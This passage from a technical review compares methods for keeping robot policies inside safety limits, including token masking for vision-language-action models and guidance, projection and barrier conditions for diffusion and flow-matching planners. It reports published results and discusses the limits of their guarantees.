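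Token policies offer a better option because they choose the axes one after another. By the time the policy gets to $z$, the software knows $x$ and $y$, and it can calculate what remains of the 25 mm:

$$|z| \le \sqrt{25^2 - x^2 - y^2}$$

After the policy outputs $x = 20$ mm and $y = 10$ mm, the limit on $z$ is 11.2 mm, which leaves a little under 60 bins. The arm can still move the full 25 mm in any direction, to within one bin, and no combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ exceeds that distance.

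However, the last axis gets only the movement that the other axes leave available. Suppose the policy wants to lift the gripper over a cup with the step (20, 10, 30). That step is 37 mm long, which exceeds the limit. The mask leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged and cuts $z$ to 11 mm, so the gripper runs into the cup even though its speed is within the limit. Shortening the whole step in proportion would keep the direction and give about (13, 7, 20), but a mask can't do that because the policy has already output $x$ by the time the mask limits $z$. Putting $z$ first in the token order would help in this case but hurt in some other case.

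A mask can also leave no permitted token to choose. The speed limit never causes this, since a tiny movement on the remaining axes is always allowed, but a rule that *requires* movement can. If the hand is too close to a wall and must retreat, the first joint's token may move it so far forward that no choice for the other joints can compensate. The software therefore has to check each token together with those already chosen, to make sure that at least one permitted command begins with that sequence. This check takes one square root for a speed limit, but it requires a search for a collision rule on seven joints.

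Masking limits the speed the policy commands, which can differ from the arm's actual speed. If the arm falls behind its target in one step, it may move faster than 250 mm per second in the next to catch up.

### SafeDec: a mask that predicts where the robot will be

A rule about position needs a prediction of where each token leads. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, added one to the decoding step. Their robot drives around simulated homes looking for objects, and an engineer gives it a rule in signal temporal logic. For every candidate action, the software predicts the next position with a unicycle model, in which the robot either rolls along its heading or turns:

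$$p_{t+1} = p_t + d\,(\cos\theta_t,\ \sin\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta\theta$$

Hard constrained decoding appends the predicted position to the path so far, evaluates the rule on the result, and masks every action that leads to a violation.

The soft version, robustness constrained decoding, uses the rule's robustness score $r_i$ (positive if the predicted path satisfies the rule, negative if it doesn't) to adjust the policy's scores:

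$$\tilde s_i = s_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the bonus grows with robustness, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the bonus gets relative to the policy's own scores. Suppose the policy would give two actions equal probability without the bonus, one ending 10 cm inside the permitted area and the other 10 cm outside. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ (values chosen for illustration), the forbidden action still has a 12% chance of being chosen. Kapoor and colleagues defend this leniency by arguing that the prediction may be slightly off, so an action that looks marginally unsafe may be fine.

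They tried both versions on three navigation policies, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer. One rule required the robot to stay out of certain one-square-metre regions, and the other required it to stay within randomly selected rooms. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of runs that satisfied the rule and the second is the share that completed the task, averaged over 200 episodes.

| Rule | Policy | No mask | Hard | Soft |
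|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | SPOC | 72.0% / 82.5% | 100% / 72.5% | 93.0% / 76.0% |
| Stay out | Flare | 75.5% / 82.0% | 100% / 81.0% | 83.0% / 82.5% |
| Stay out | PoliFormer | 77.0% / 82.5% | 100% / 78.5% | 87.5% / 83.5% |
| Stay in | SPOC | 78.0% / 81.5% | 100% / 76.5% | 95.5% / 80.0% |
| Stay in | Flare | 68.0% / 81.0% | 100% / 67.5% | 80.0% / 71.5% |
| Stay in | PoliFormer | 73.0% / 81.5% | 100% / 72.5% | 85.5% / 77.5% |

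Hard masking eliminated violations but lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 percentage points. Soft weighting usually lowered it less, but the robot still broke the rule in 4.5% to 20% of runs. That may be acceptable for a rule like "keep off the carpet", but it would not be for a rule that keeps the robot away from a staircase.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested a simple filter that lets the policy choose freely and makes the robot turn on the spot if the chosen action would break the rule. The filter also reached 100% satisfaction. Hard masking's task completion rate was 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher, presumably because it falls back on the policy's second choice. With 200 episodes, each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, so no single gap is strong evidence of a difference, though all six favor hard masking.

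The version presented at the 2026 ICML conference extends the test to four rules, adding an ordering rule (enter region two only after region one) and a no-return rule (never re-enter a region after leaving it). Hard masking still satisfies every rule but lowers the success rate by 1 to 10 points. According to Kapoor and colleagues' conference poster, the advantage over filtering is 0.5 to 3 points, and soft weighting stays within 0.5 to 6.5 points of the original success rate. They also applied the method to two policies already trained for safety. The benchmark's own measure of unsafe behaviour fell substantially but not to zero, probably because it includes events the formulas don't cover, such as bumping into furniture.

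The guarantee depends on the unicycle model. In a test with random errors of 1 cm and 1 degree per step, satisfaction fell only slightly for all three policies. But those errors are 5% of a normal forward step and 3.3% of a turn, which is mild compared with a wheel slipping on a wet floor. The software also needs the robot's position, which the simulator supplies. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes such methods as supporting a "narrow but strong" claim, relative to the encoded constraint and interface.

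Even with a perfect model, masking one token at a time distorts the policy's choices. Kapoor and colleagues define the ideal result as the policy's original distribution over whole sequences, restricted to those that satisfy the rule. In the speed example, suppose the policy picks $x = 24$ mm with probability 60% and $x = 5$ mm with probability 40%. After 24 mm, its continuation is too fast 95% of the time, and after 5 mm it never is. Among complete steps that obey the limit, only 7% start with 24 mm. But the mask permits the 24 mm token, so the policy still picks it 60% of the time. The mask then restricts the other axes to the small range still allowed, producing a legal command that the policy would rarely have chosen by itself.

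### Why a driving robot is the easy case

The 2025 version was called *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*. The ICML title limits the claim to navigation policies, which is a substantive restriction. Yüksel and Aksaray, who used the same three policies, report that the policies share a driving vocabulary of six actions: moving 20 cm forward or back, and turning 30 or 6 degrees in either direction. The software can test all six almost instantly. Each token also has a fixed physical meaning, so predicting its effect takes one line of arithmetic.

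Turning on the spot also helps, because in the unicycle model it doesn't change the robot's position. A robot outside the forbidden region will still be outside it after a turn, so under a "stay out" or "stay in" rule the mask always leaves at least one permitted action. This largely explains the perfect scores.

Masking is harder for an arm. With seven dimensions and 256 bins, the software has to check 1,792 candidate tokens per command and about 57,000 for a chunk of 32. After the first token, it can't yet compute where the arm will go, because six numbers are missing. Holding still is not always a safe default, for instance when the gripper is pressing on something or a person is moving towards the arm.

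### Looking past the next action

SafeDec asks whether the next action breaks the rule. Yüksel and Aksaray ask whether the robot could still satisfy the rule afterwards, which is what deadlines require. They first train a second policy whose only job is to satisfy the formula. Then, for each of the main policy's candidate actions, the software simulates that action followed by the second policy until the formula's time runs out. If the simulated path satisfies the formula, the action goes into the permitted set $S_t$. The main policy then samples from

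$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{Z} \ \text{ for } a \in S_t, \qquad Z = \sum_{a \in S_t} \pi(a)$$

and every other action gets zero. This is the ordinary mask again, but Yüksel and Aksaray derive it as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions that put no weight on forbidden actions, it is the closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reason takes one line. For any distribution $q$ on $S_t$,

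$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$$

and the first term on the right is smallest, namely zero, when $q = \pi^*$. The leftover $-\log Z$ measures how much the mask has to overrule the policy. When $Z$ is 0.9, the policy was mostly going to obey anyway. When $Z$ is 0.01, it was almost certain to do something forbidden, and an operator might want to know about that even though the mask blocked it.

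Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will satisfy the formula if the simulation matches reality exactly and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position. Under these conditions, the robot starts with a way to satisfy the formula, and the mask allows only actions that keep one available. If the main task ends early, the second policy takes over and satisfies the formula.

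The test rule required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, and to stay out of two others while looking for a laptop. The unmodified policies had no information about the rule and never satisfied it. With the mask, all three satisfied it in every one of 200 runs. The table shows how often they also found the laptop, with separate results for the second policy's two training methods.

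| Policy | No mask | Funnel method | TGPO method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Flare | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The rule is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the second policy. An action is permitted only if the second policy can complete the task afterwards, so a weak policy rules out actions that a better one could have recovered from. SPOC was affected most badly. It was trained only by imitation, and such policies tend to perform poorly in situations their demonstrations didn't cover, which a mask may lead them into.

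If the real robot drifts from the prediction, the permitted set can become empty. The software then follows the second policy without a guarantee. The method also needs a map of the home and assumes that nothing in the home moves. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same concern about later consequences to VLAs.

### Tokens that don't stand for a movement

Every mask so far relies on tokens with a known physical meaning. Bins have such a meaning, but they produce long sequences, and newer tokenizers replace bins by compressing the whole action chunk.

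FAST is the best known of these. For each dimension, it takes the planned values $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites them as a sum of waves:

$$C_k = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} a_t \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(t+\tfrac12)}{H}\right)$$

The coefficient $C_0$ describes the average, and coefficients with higher $k$ describe faster oscillations. FAST drops the small high-frequency coefficients, rounds the rest and lists them as integers. Byte-pair encoding, a compression method from language models, then replaces frequent runs of integers with single tokens. In the *OAT* experiments (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), this shortened a chunk of 32 commands on LIBERO from 224 tokens to about 44.

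Masking is difficult because each coefficient affects every time step. In a chunk of two commands, for example, the two coefficients are, up to scaling, the sum and the difference of the commands. Suppose each command is limited to 25 mm. If the sum is 40 mm, the commands may be 20 and 20 mm, which is allowed, or 30 and 10 mm, which is not. The software can't determine which until it has the difference. It could forbid a sum of 60 mm right away, because one of the two commands would have to be at least 30 mm.

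Masking is still possible in principle. Each limit becomes an inequality over all the coefficients of a dimension, and the software can check whether any remaining choice of coefficients satisfies all the inequalities. But it would have to do this for every candidate token at every position, which means solving about 45,000 small optimisation problems per chunk with FAST's usual vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. A single token may also fix several coefficients in different dimensions.

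FAST also has a more basic problem. A token can stand for one coefficient or many, so nothing ensures that a sequence decodes to the right number of them. The problem isn't always crippling, since π0-FAST clears tables on real robots, but the FAST policies that Liu and colleagues trained produced some sequences that the decoder couldn't use. Software handles such sequences in different ways. In the setup of *ActionCodec2* (2026), decoding aborts and the robot rests for the length of the chunk. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) lists padding, truncation, rejection and constrained decoding as alternatives. Padding and truncation seem risky because the coefficients are in a fixed order. If one is missing near the start, every later one shifts out of place, and a value meant for the wrist may go to the gripper. Liu and colleagues saw FAST produce "unstable, overly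 aggressive" motion on a real arm.

Constrained decoding would solve the length problem. Each token expands to a known number of coefficients, so the software can mask any token that would overshoot the total. Like the grammar for text commands, this mask ensures that the command is valid but doesn't check whether it is safe.

### Ordered tokens and drafts

Liu and colleagues designed OAT (Ordered Action Tokenization) partly to avoid undecodable sequences. A neural network compresses each chunk of 32 commands into eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. During training, the software randomly hides later tokens, so the network learns to put the coarse shape of the movement into the early tokens and the details into the rest. A second network, the decoder, can turn any number of leading tokens into a complete chunk.

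A checker can examine a full draft of the movement after every token, which could help with masking, but the early drafts are inaccurate. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the mean squared error was 0.446 after two tokens, 0.038 after four and 0.009 after eight. Later tokens may change whether the movement crosses the wall, so checking an early draft could pass a bad movement or reject a good one. An exact check is possible only at the eighth token, when each of the 1,000 candidates decodes to a definite chunk. Software could decode them all and mask the bad ones, but the first seven tokens have already fixed most of the movement, so there may be no acceptable candidate.

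ReAT, a related tokenizer, starts from an empty draft and uses each token to correct the draft so far. Each correction depends on the draft as well as the token, so the same token can have different effects in different situations, and a fixed list of forbidden tokens would be meaningless. But Zhan and colleagues cap the size of each correction, and the decoder keeps every command within the normal range whatever tokens it receives. Both features could help with safety. If the remaining corrections can't move a command by more than, say, 5 mm in total, a draft that stays 5 mm inside the limit is safe no matter which tokens follow. A fixed limit on each axis needs no mask if the decoder enforces it.

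### Tokens that don't arrive in order

The speed-limit mask worked because $x$ and $y$ were known before $z$. Some newer policies give up this ordering to save time. In discrete diffusion, the model fills in many tokens in parallel and commits to the ones it is most confident about. In discrete flow matching, it can revise any token at any step. *DFM-VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-matching policy that starts from random tokens and repeatedly predicts the finished sequence. For each position, the policy then computes a rate $\lambda$ of moving towards that prediction, and over a short interval $h$ the token changes with probability $1 - e^{-h\lambda}$. In the last few steps, the policy stops sampling and takes the most likely token at every position.

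Masking can still enforce a rule that limits one number at a time. The software can mask forbidden bins in every position at every step, but it needs to do so only in the final step, because the robot never executes the earlier versions. A rule that combines numbers is harder to enforce. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ all change in the same step, each can end up at 20 mm regardless of the others, which again produces a 35 mm diagonal move.

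Language-model researchers have run into the same difficulty. Constrained decoding was built to handle one token at a time, so *DINGO*, by Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, proposes a different decoding method for diffusion language models. The model supplies probabilities for a whole block of tokens, and dynamic programming then finds the most likely string for the block that matches a given pattern (a regular expression). On symbolic mathematics and structured data, this improved results by up to 68 percentage points over unconstrained generation.

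The method isn't specific to text, so it might also work for the speed limit. The software would go through the axes in order and track how much of the squared limit they have used. With 256 bins, that amount can take at most about two thousand different values, few enough to search exhaustively. A collision rule would be harder to handle because the software would have to track the arm's pose.

### What tokens cost in performance

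If masking works best with simple tokens, it matters how well policies that use them perform. Two groups have compared simple tokens with the alternatives on LIBERO, using chunks of 32 commands.

| Output | What one token stands for | Success (Liu and colleagues) | Success (Zhan and colleagues) | Time per chunk, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | One number | 14.4% | 12.1% | 517 / 381 ms |
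| FAST | A run of wave coefficients | 23.0% | 21.0% | 114 / 98 ms |
| OAT, 8 tokens | Part of a coarse-to-fine description | 56.3% | 61.5% | 27 / 21 ms |
| ReAT, 8 tokens | A correction to a draft | – | 71.2% | – / 24 ms |
| Diffusion Policy | No tokens | 36.6% | 67.9% | 42 / 24 ms |

Binned policies do worst by a wide margin. On a real arm, the binned policy put a ball in a cup in 4 of 20 attempts, against 16 for OAT and 14 for diffusion, and Liu and colleagues attribute its poor result mainly to the delay. It is harder to say whether using tokens in itself hurts performance. OAT beats diffusion by 20 points in one column and loses by 6 in the other, mostly because the diffusion baseline's score nearly doubled between the two papers. Shiba's experiments suggest that tokens are a greater disadvantage when vision is better. In his larger models, a stronger image encoder raised Diffusion Policy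 from 44.0% to 70.0% but OAT only from 48.0% to 58.4%. A bigger vocabulary doesn't always help, since OAT did worse with 4,375 tokens than with 1,000 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

The poor results from bins, however, may have more to do with their number than their simplicity. Chen and colleagues use a tokenizer even simpler than 256 bins. It rounds each number to one of 2,001 values between −1 and 1, and it trains the tokens' internal representations so that nearby values have similar ones. Because the policy refines all the tokens in parallel, the long sequence matters less. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with five tasks in a row, the policy completed 4.58 tasks on average, compared with 4.44 without this tokenizer. Yi and colleagues' text commands are also readable. Without any robot training, a 27-billion-parameter model picked up a cucumber in 93% of trials but folded a towel in only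 33%.

So a policy can have tokens that a person can interpret and still perform well. But Chen and colleagues achieved this by giving up the left-to-right decoding that made the speed-limit mask easy.

### When the tokens never reach the motors

None of this applies to a policy that, like π0.7, uses tokens only for training and moves the robot with a separate flow-matching head. Liu and colleagues report that the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks, also combined FAST tokens with flow experts.

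The token scores might still be useful as a warning. Both outputs learn from the same recordings, so if the backbone gives most of its probability to forbidden tokens, the flow head may well be about to generate a similar action. But the two outputs can differ, and computing the tokens at run time would restore part of the delay that the flow head was meant to remove. A rule for such a policy has to act on the continuous numbers, either while the head generates them or afterwards. One option is a form of masking for continuous actions.

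## Can diffusion and flow-matching policies be kept inside limits while they generate?

A diffusion or flow-matching head turns noise into real numbers, so it has no token scores to mask. The closest equivalent to masking is to let the head generate a full chunk of actions, check it, and start again from fresh noise if it breaks the rule. The chunks that pass follow the policy's own distribution restricted to the permitted set, while token-by-token masking only approximates that distribution.

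The drawback is that finding an acceptable path can take many attempts. In *Safe Flow Matching*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary flow-matching planner on a simulated robot that had to cross a plane with obstacles, and only 11% of its paths avoided collisions. At that rate, finding an acceptable path takes nine attempts on average, or 2.4 seconds at 0.26 seconds per attempt. If only one path in a thousand were acceptable, the robot would wait more than four minutes on average.

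Researchers therefore intervene earlier, while the policy is still turning noise into a command. They steer the sample away from violations (guidance), move it back into the permitted set (projection), or restrict the directions it can move in (barrier conditions). Most have tested these methods on planners, which use the same sampling process but generate a path of waypoints between a start and a goal instead of commands from camera images.

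### Guidance: making violations less likely

Guidance needs a cost $c$ that is zero for a permitted command and grows with the size of the violation. At each step of a diffusion sampler, the software adds the slope of this cost to the predicted noise:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(a^t,t,o) + \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{a^t}\,c(\hat a^0)$$

Here $\hat a^0$ is the sampler's current estimate of the clean command, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so the sample moves towards lower cost.

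Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, give the distribution that guidance aims for:

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\, e^{-\lambda c(a)}$$

A command with $\lambda c = 3$ keeps 5% of its former weight relative to a permitted one. Like SafeDec's soft weighting, this leaves every forbidden command possible. The sampler also only approximates this target. The correct slope depends on the costs of all the clean commands that a noisy sample could become, but the usual shortcut evaluates the cost only at the single estimate $\hat a^0$. Guidance therefore can't guarantee that any particular command is permitted.

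### Projection: moving the sample back

Projection replaces the result of each sampling step with the nearest point in the permitted set $\mathcal C$:

$$a^{t-1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal C}\big(\text{ordinary step from } a^t\big), \qquad \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal C}(x) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal C} \lVert y - x\rVert^2$$

If the last operation is a projection and the solver finds a permitted point, the output satisfies the limits. If the permitted set is convex, such as a box of joint limits, the nearest point is unique and a standard solver finds it quickly. If the set is nonconvex, such as the joint angles that keep an arm behind a wall, the solver may return a point that is only locally the nearest, or fail to find a permitted point.

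Projecting throughout generation also alters samples that would have ended within the limits anyway. Suppose a wall is at 60 cm and a flow-matching head is moving a sample from a noise value of 100 cm to a final position of 40 cm. Halfway there, the sample is at 70 cm, so projection moves it to 60 cm, even though the final position would have obeyed the rule. But a halfway value of 60 cm fits a different path, such as one from 100 cm to 20 cm, so the head may now steer towards a different command. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of earlier methods. The rule applies to the finished plan, but those methods impose it on noisy intermediate samples that the robot never executes.

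If the software projects only at the end of generation, the nearest permitted point may be one that the policy would almost never generate, because the projection does not account for which movements resemble the demonstrations. In *Inference-stage Adaptation-projection Strategy Adapts Diffusion Policy to Cross-manipulators Scenarios*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compromise by projecting only in roughly the last five denoising steps. Their policy outputs displacements, so the software adds them up to get the height at each point in the chunk. It then looks for the smallest correction that keeps every height at least 1 cm above the limit.

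Yao and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm, with a policy trained on one gripper and then run with six. Over 30 pick-and-place trials, the full method succeeded 28 times, compared with 10 without the adaptation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because the method also rescales the robot's measured pose to account for the new gripper's length. Each gripper had only five trials, so a single failure changes its score by 20 percentage points. Their statement that the height limit holds with probability one applies to the height calculated from the commands, not to the arm's actual height.

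### SafeFlow: a barrier for the sampling process

A barrier condition restricts how the sample moves instead of relocating it afterwards. SafeFlow, the method from *Safe Flow Matching*, adds a correction $u$ to the learned velocity field:

$$\frac{dA}{d\tau} = v_\theta(A,\tau,o) + u$$

For each waypoint $s_i$ of the path, with a function $h$ that is positive in the permitted region, the correction has to satisfy

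$$\nabla h(s_i)^{\top}(v_i + u_i) \ge -\varphi\,h(s_i)$$

This is the same CBF inequality, but "time" here means the sampler's progress from noise ($\tau = 0$) to finished path ($\tau = 1$). The sampler moves a waypoint in memory, and the robot has not yet acted on it.

An ordinary CBF keeps a state safe if it starts safe, but sampling starts from random noise, which often puts waypoints inside an obstacle. If the gain $\varphi$ is constant, these waypoints move towards the obstacle's edge ever more slowly and may never reach it. With a gain of 5, the condition allows a waypoint that starts 1 metre inside to still be 7 mm inside when sampling ends.

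SafeFlow therefore lets the gain grow with $\tau$ while a waypoint is in the forbidden region. The worst final value that the condition allows is

$$h(1) = h(0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^1 \varphi(\tau)\,d\tau\Big)$$

For a negative $h(0)$, this reaches zero only if the integral is infinite, so the gain must grow without bound as sampling ends, and it must grow fast enough. A gain of $1/\sqrt{1-\tau}$ becomes infinite at the end, but its integral is only 2, which leaves 14% of the original violation. A gain of $1/(1-\tau)$ works and gives $h(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,h(0)$. The waypoint's required speed stays finite because it equals the gain times the remaining violation, and here the violation shrinks exactly as fast as the gain grows.

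Many corrections satisfy the condition, and SafeFlow takes the smallest. With one obstacle, this has a closed form:

$$u_i = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; -\nabla h^{\top} v_i - \varphi h\big)}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

If the learned velocity already satisfies the condition, the correction is zero.

The guarantee assumes that a suitable correction always exists, but none does if a waypoint lands exactly on the centre of a round obstacle and $h$ is based on squared distance, because the slope of $h$ is zero there and the formula divides by zero. Dai and colleagues' definition of a valid barrier function also requires the finished path to be safe, which is what their theorem concludes, so the real support for the guarantee comes from the argument about the gain. That argument assumes continuous time, while real samplers take a limited number of steps. With $N$ equal steps and a gain of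 $1/(1-\tau)$, the last step has a gain of $N$ and a length of $1/N$, so it removes the entire remaining violation if the obstacle's edge is flat but can miss slightly if the edge is curved.

In 1,000 simulated trials in two dimensions, SafeFlow raised the share of collision-free paths from 11% to 100%, and the time per path from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds. For a seven-joint Franka arm with unfamiliar obstacles, the share rose from 14% to 100%, and generation took nearly three times as long. Dai and colleagues didn't report task success for either test, but they measured how far the paths' end points departed from those in the data. For the arm, this divergence rose from 0.023 to 0.061.

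Their strongest baseline was SafeDiffuser, an earlier method by Wei Xiao and colleagues that applies barrier conditions to diffusion planners. Its three variants produced collision-free paths in only 5% to 16% of trials on the plane and 39% to 69% with the arm. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which violates the assumption that sampling starts in the safe region. But when Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, ran the same three variants in a simulated maze, two kept clear of the obstacles and the third overstepped the limit only slightly, though they found a different fault with SafeDiffuser's paths. The tasks and settings differed, so neither result settles how safe SafeDiffuser is.

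### Waypoints that get stuck

A path can satisfy the rule at every waypoint and still cross an obstacle. Noise may scatter the waypoints on both sides of the obstacle. Because the barrier handles each waypoint separately, it may hold some against the left edge and others against the right edge until sampling ends, so the finished path jumps from one side to the other. Yang and colleagues call this a local trap and detect it by looking for neighbouring waypoints that are too far apart.

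This happens because the obstacle makes the permitted region nonconvex. A waypoint on the wrong side of the obstacle would have to go back through the forbidden region to join the others, and the barrier prevents that. A height limit has no left and right side, so waypoints can slide along it freely.

SafeFlowMatcher, their remedy, generates the path in two phases. It first runs the flow-matching model without any constraint, usually in a single large step, to get a rough but connected path. It then refines that path with a weakened velocity field, $\alpha(1-\tau)v_\theta$, and enforces the barrier only in this second phase. For the corrected velocity $w_i$ of each waypoint, the condition is

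$$\nabla h(s_i)^{\top} w_i \ge -k\,\mathrm{sgn}(h-\delta)\,\lvert h-\delta\rvert^{\rho}, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. The exponent does the job of SafeFlow's growing gain. As a waypoint approaches the edge, $\lvert h-\delta\rvert^{\rho}$ shrinks more slowly than the violation itself, so the waypoint keeps moving and arrives by

$$\tau \le \frac{(\delta - h(0))^{1-\rho}}{k\,(1-\rho)}$$

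With $\rho = 0.5$, $k = 2$ and a starting shortfall of 0.25, the waypoint is safe by halfway through the second phase. The designer has to choose $k$ and $\rho$ so that this time is less than 1. In the maze, Yang and colleagues also relax the condition early in the second phase, and the time until they remove this slack adds to the bound.

In 100 trials in a maze with two obstacles, 69% to 100% of SafeDiffuser's paths had a trap, depending on the variant. When flow matching replaced diffusion but the barrier was still active from the start, 12% to 100% did. None of SafeFlowMatcher's paths had a trap, but 2% did when the early slack was removed. SafeFlowMatcher also had the highest task score, 1.63 compared with 1.44 to 1.51 for SafeDiffuser. It took 0.023 seconds per path with four refinement steps, while SafeDiffuser took 1.2 seconds.

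The advantage was smaller on a simulated block-stacking task (0.76 against 0.72), where all the barrier methods respected the limits. Yang and colleagues describe the permitted region in that task as relatively open or convex, so traps were less of a problem.

### Correcting a VLA's whole trajectory

The planners above generate positions, which a barrier can check directly. A VLA that outputs velocities needs a conversion first. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, add one to π0.5, which in their setup generates chunks of ten commands in ten sampling steps. After every sampling step, the software adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper would go:

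$$p_j = p_0 + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{j} a_k$$

It treats the gripper as an ellipsoid and each obstacle as a sphere, and calculates the clearance $B_j$ at each predicted position, less a margin of 1 cm. If any clearance shrinks too fast, the software looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the whole chunk that satisfies

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B_j(a+\delta) \ge (1-\eta)\,B_{j-1}(a+\delta), \qquad j = 1,\dots,10$$

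With $\eta = 0.9$, the gripper may use up to 90% of its remaining clearance in one step. The problem has 30 unknowns (three velocity components for each of ten commands), and a solver solves it in less than a millisecond. The software adds $\delta$ to the chunk, and the next sampling step starts from the corrected chunk.

Because the position at step ten depends on all ten velocities, the solver can avoid a collision there by changing the first few commands slightly. A filter that checks only the next command has to make a large correction at the last moment. English and colleagues compared their method with AEGIS, a filter of this kind, on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles.

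| Method | No collision | Task success | Task success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS, one command at a time | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Correction of the whole chunk | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

The whole-chunk method improves task success much more than safety. English and colleagues attribute this to the later sampling steps, which can adapt the rest of the movement to a correction. Their results don't separate this effect from the benefit of looking ten steps ahead, because AEGIS does neither. Giaretta and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the clearances are computed from the noisy chunk, but this evidently doesn't ruin the result.

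About 17% of episodes still ended in a collision, even though the last correction comes after the last sampling step, so the finished chunk satisfies the inequality whenever the solver succeeds. The collisions probably result from limitations of the model behind the inequality. It covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit things, and it assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded. The ellipsoid can also underestimate the space needed. In one task, the new method avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, against 78% for AEGIS. Both figures would probably be lower on a real robot, because the obstacle positions for the new method came from the simulator.

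### Do the guarantees show up in the results?

DiRecT tries to combine a hard limit with an undisturbed sampler. At each step it lets the diffusion model denoise as usual and calculates the clean plan $\hat a^0$ that the noisy sample currently implies. It then finds the nearest permitted plan $x^\star$ and moves the noisy sample by a scaled version of the difference:

$$x^\star = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal C}\ \lVert x - \hat a^0\rVert^2, \qquad a^{t} \leftarrow a^{t} + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(x^\star - \hat a^0\big)$$

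The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is close to zero when the sample is mostly noise and approaches one at the end, so early corrections are small. In the example with the wall at 60 cm, the implied clean position would be 40 cm, so DiRecT would not change the sample. At the last step it outputs $x^\star$, so the plan is permitted if the final problem has a solution and the solver finds it.

Giaretta and colleagues compared the approaches on a simulated arm that had to reach a line while its gripper avoided six pillars and some extra obstacles that were not in the training data. In the table, "safe" is the share of 100 runs that broke no constraint, and "reached the target" is the share that finished within the allowed number of steps, safely or not.

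| Planner | Approach | Safe | Reached the target | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | No constraint | 6% | 96% | 0.22 s |
| Gradient Guidance | Guidance | 88% | 98% | 6.62 s |
| Projected Diffusion | Projection at every step | 77% | 97% | 1.37 s |
| SafeDiffuser | Barrier | 37% | 82% | 18.89 s |
| DiRecT | Projection of the implied clean plan | 100% | 100% | 0.69 s |

Guidance, which guarantees nothing, was safer than projection and far safer than the barrier method. This can happen partly because the guarantees apply to plans, while the table shows what the simulated arm did. A permitted plan can run along the edge of an obstacle, where a small tracking error causes a collision. To reduce the gap between plan and motion, Giaretta and colleagues added a simple linear model of the robot's dynamics as a further constraint and adapted the rival methods to use it too.

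The ranking changes on other tasks. In two simulated mazes, guidance was safe in 4% and 0% of runs, projection in 22% and 78%, and DiRecT in 97% and 94%. Projection's 78% is less impressive because its task score in that maze was only about a tenth of DiRecT's. DiRecT was much slower in the mazes, at 18 and 98 seconds per plan. That would be acceptable for planning a route in advance but too slow for reacting to a person.

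DiRecT's perfect score on the arm task is also consistent with a small failure rate. A planner that fails in 3% of runs would complete 100 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. DiRecT's developers produced the results for the competing methods, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### Plans that run along the edge

The smallest correction tends to leave a sample just inside the limit, because any further movement would make the correction larger. Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, call such corrections myopic. They replace the separate small decisions with one cost for the entire sampling process:

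$$J = \int_0^1 \Big[\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2 + \beta\,B(A,\tau)\Big]\,d\tau + \Psi(A^1)$$

The first term penalises large corrections. The barrier $B$ grows to infinity at the limit, which favours keeping a distance from the start. $\Psi$ scores the finished path, for instance by its smoothness. The limit may tighten during sampling, so that the initial noise can start inside it.

Liu, Zhang and You prove that the exact minimiser never crosses the limit under certain smoothness conditions. Computing that minimiser is impractical, so their algorithm approximates it over several rounds, and they point out that the proof doesn't cover the approximation. They suggest adding a minimum-correction filter to catch any remaining violations. This is the method they set out to replace, but it should rarely need to correct anything.

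In the maze, AegisFlow roughly doubled SafeFlowMatcher's smallest clearance from the obstacles, but it took 44 seconds per path instead of 4. On the arm task with the pillars, 98% of AegisFlow's runs reached the target safely, compared with 22% for plain flow matching. DPCC, which projects at each step, also reached 98%. AegisFlow's paths took about 10% fewer time steps than DPCC's, so looking further ahead shortened the paths on this task without making them safer.

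### Safe at the waypoints, unsafe in between

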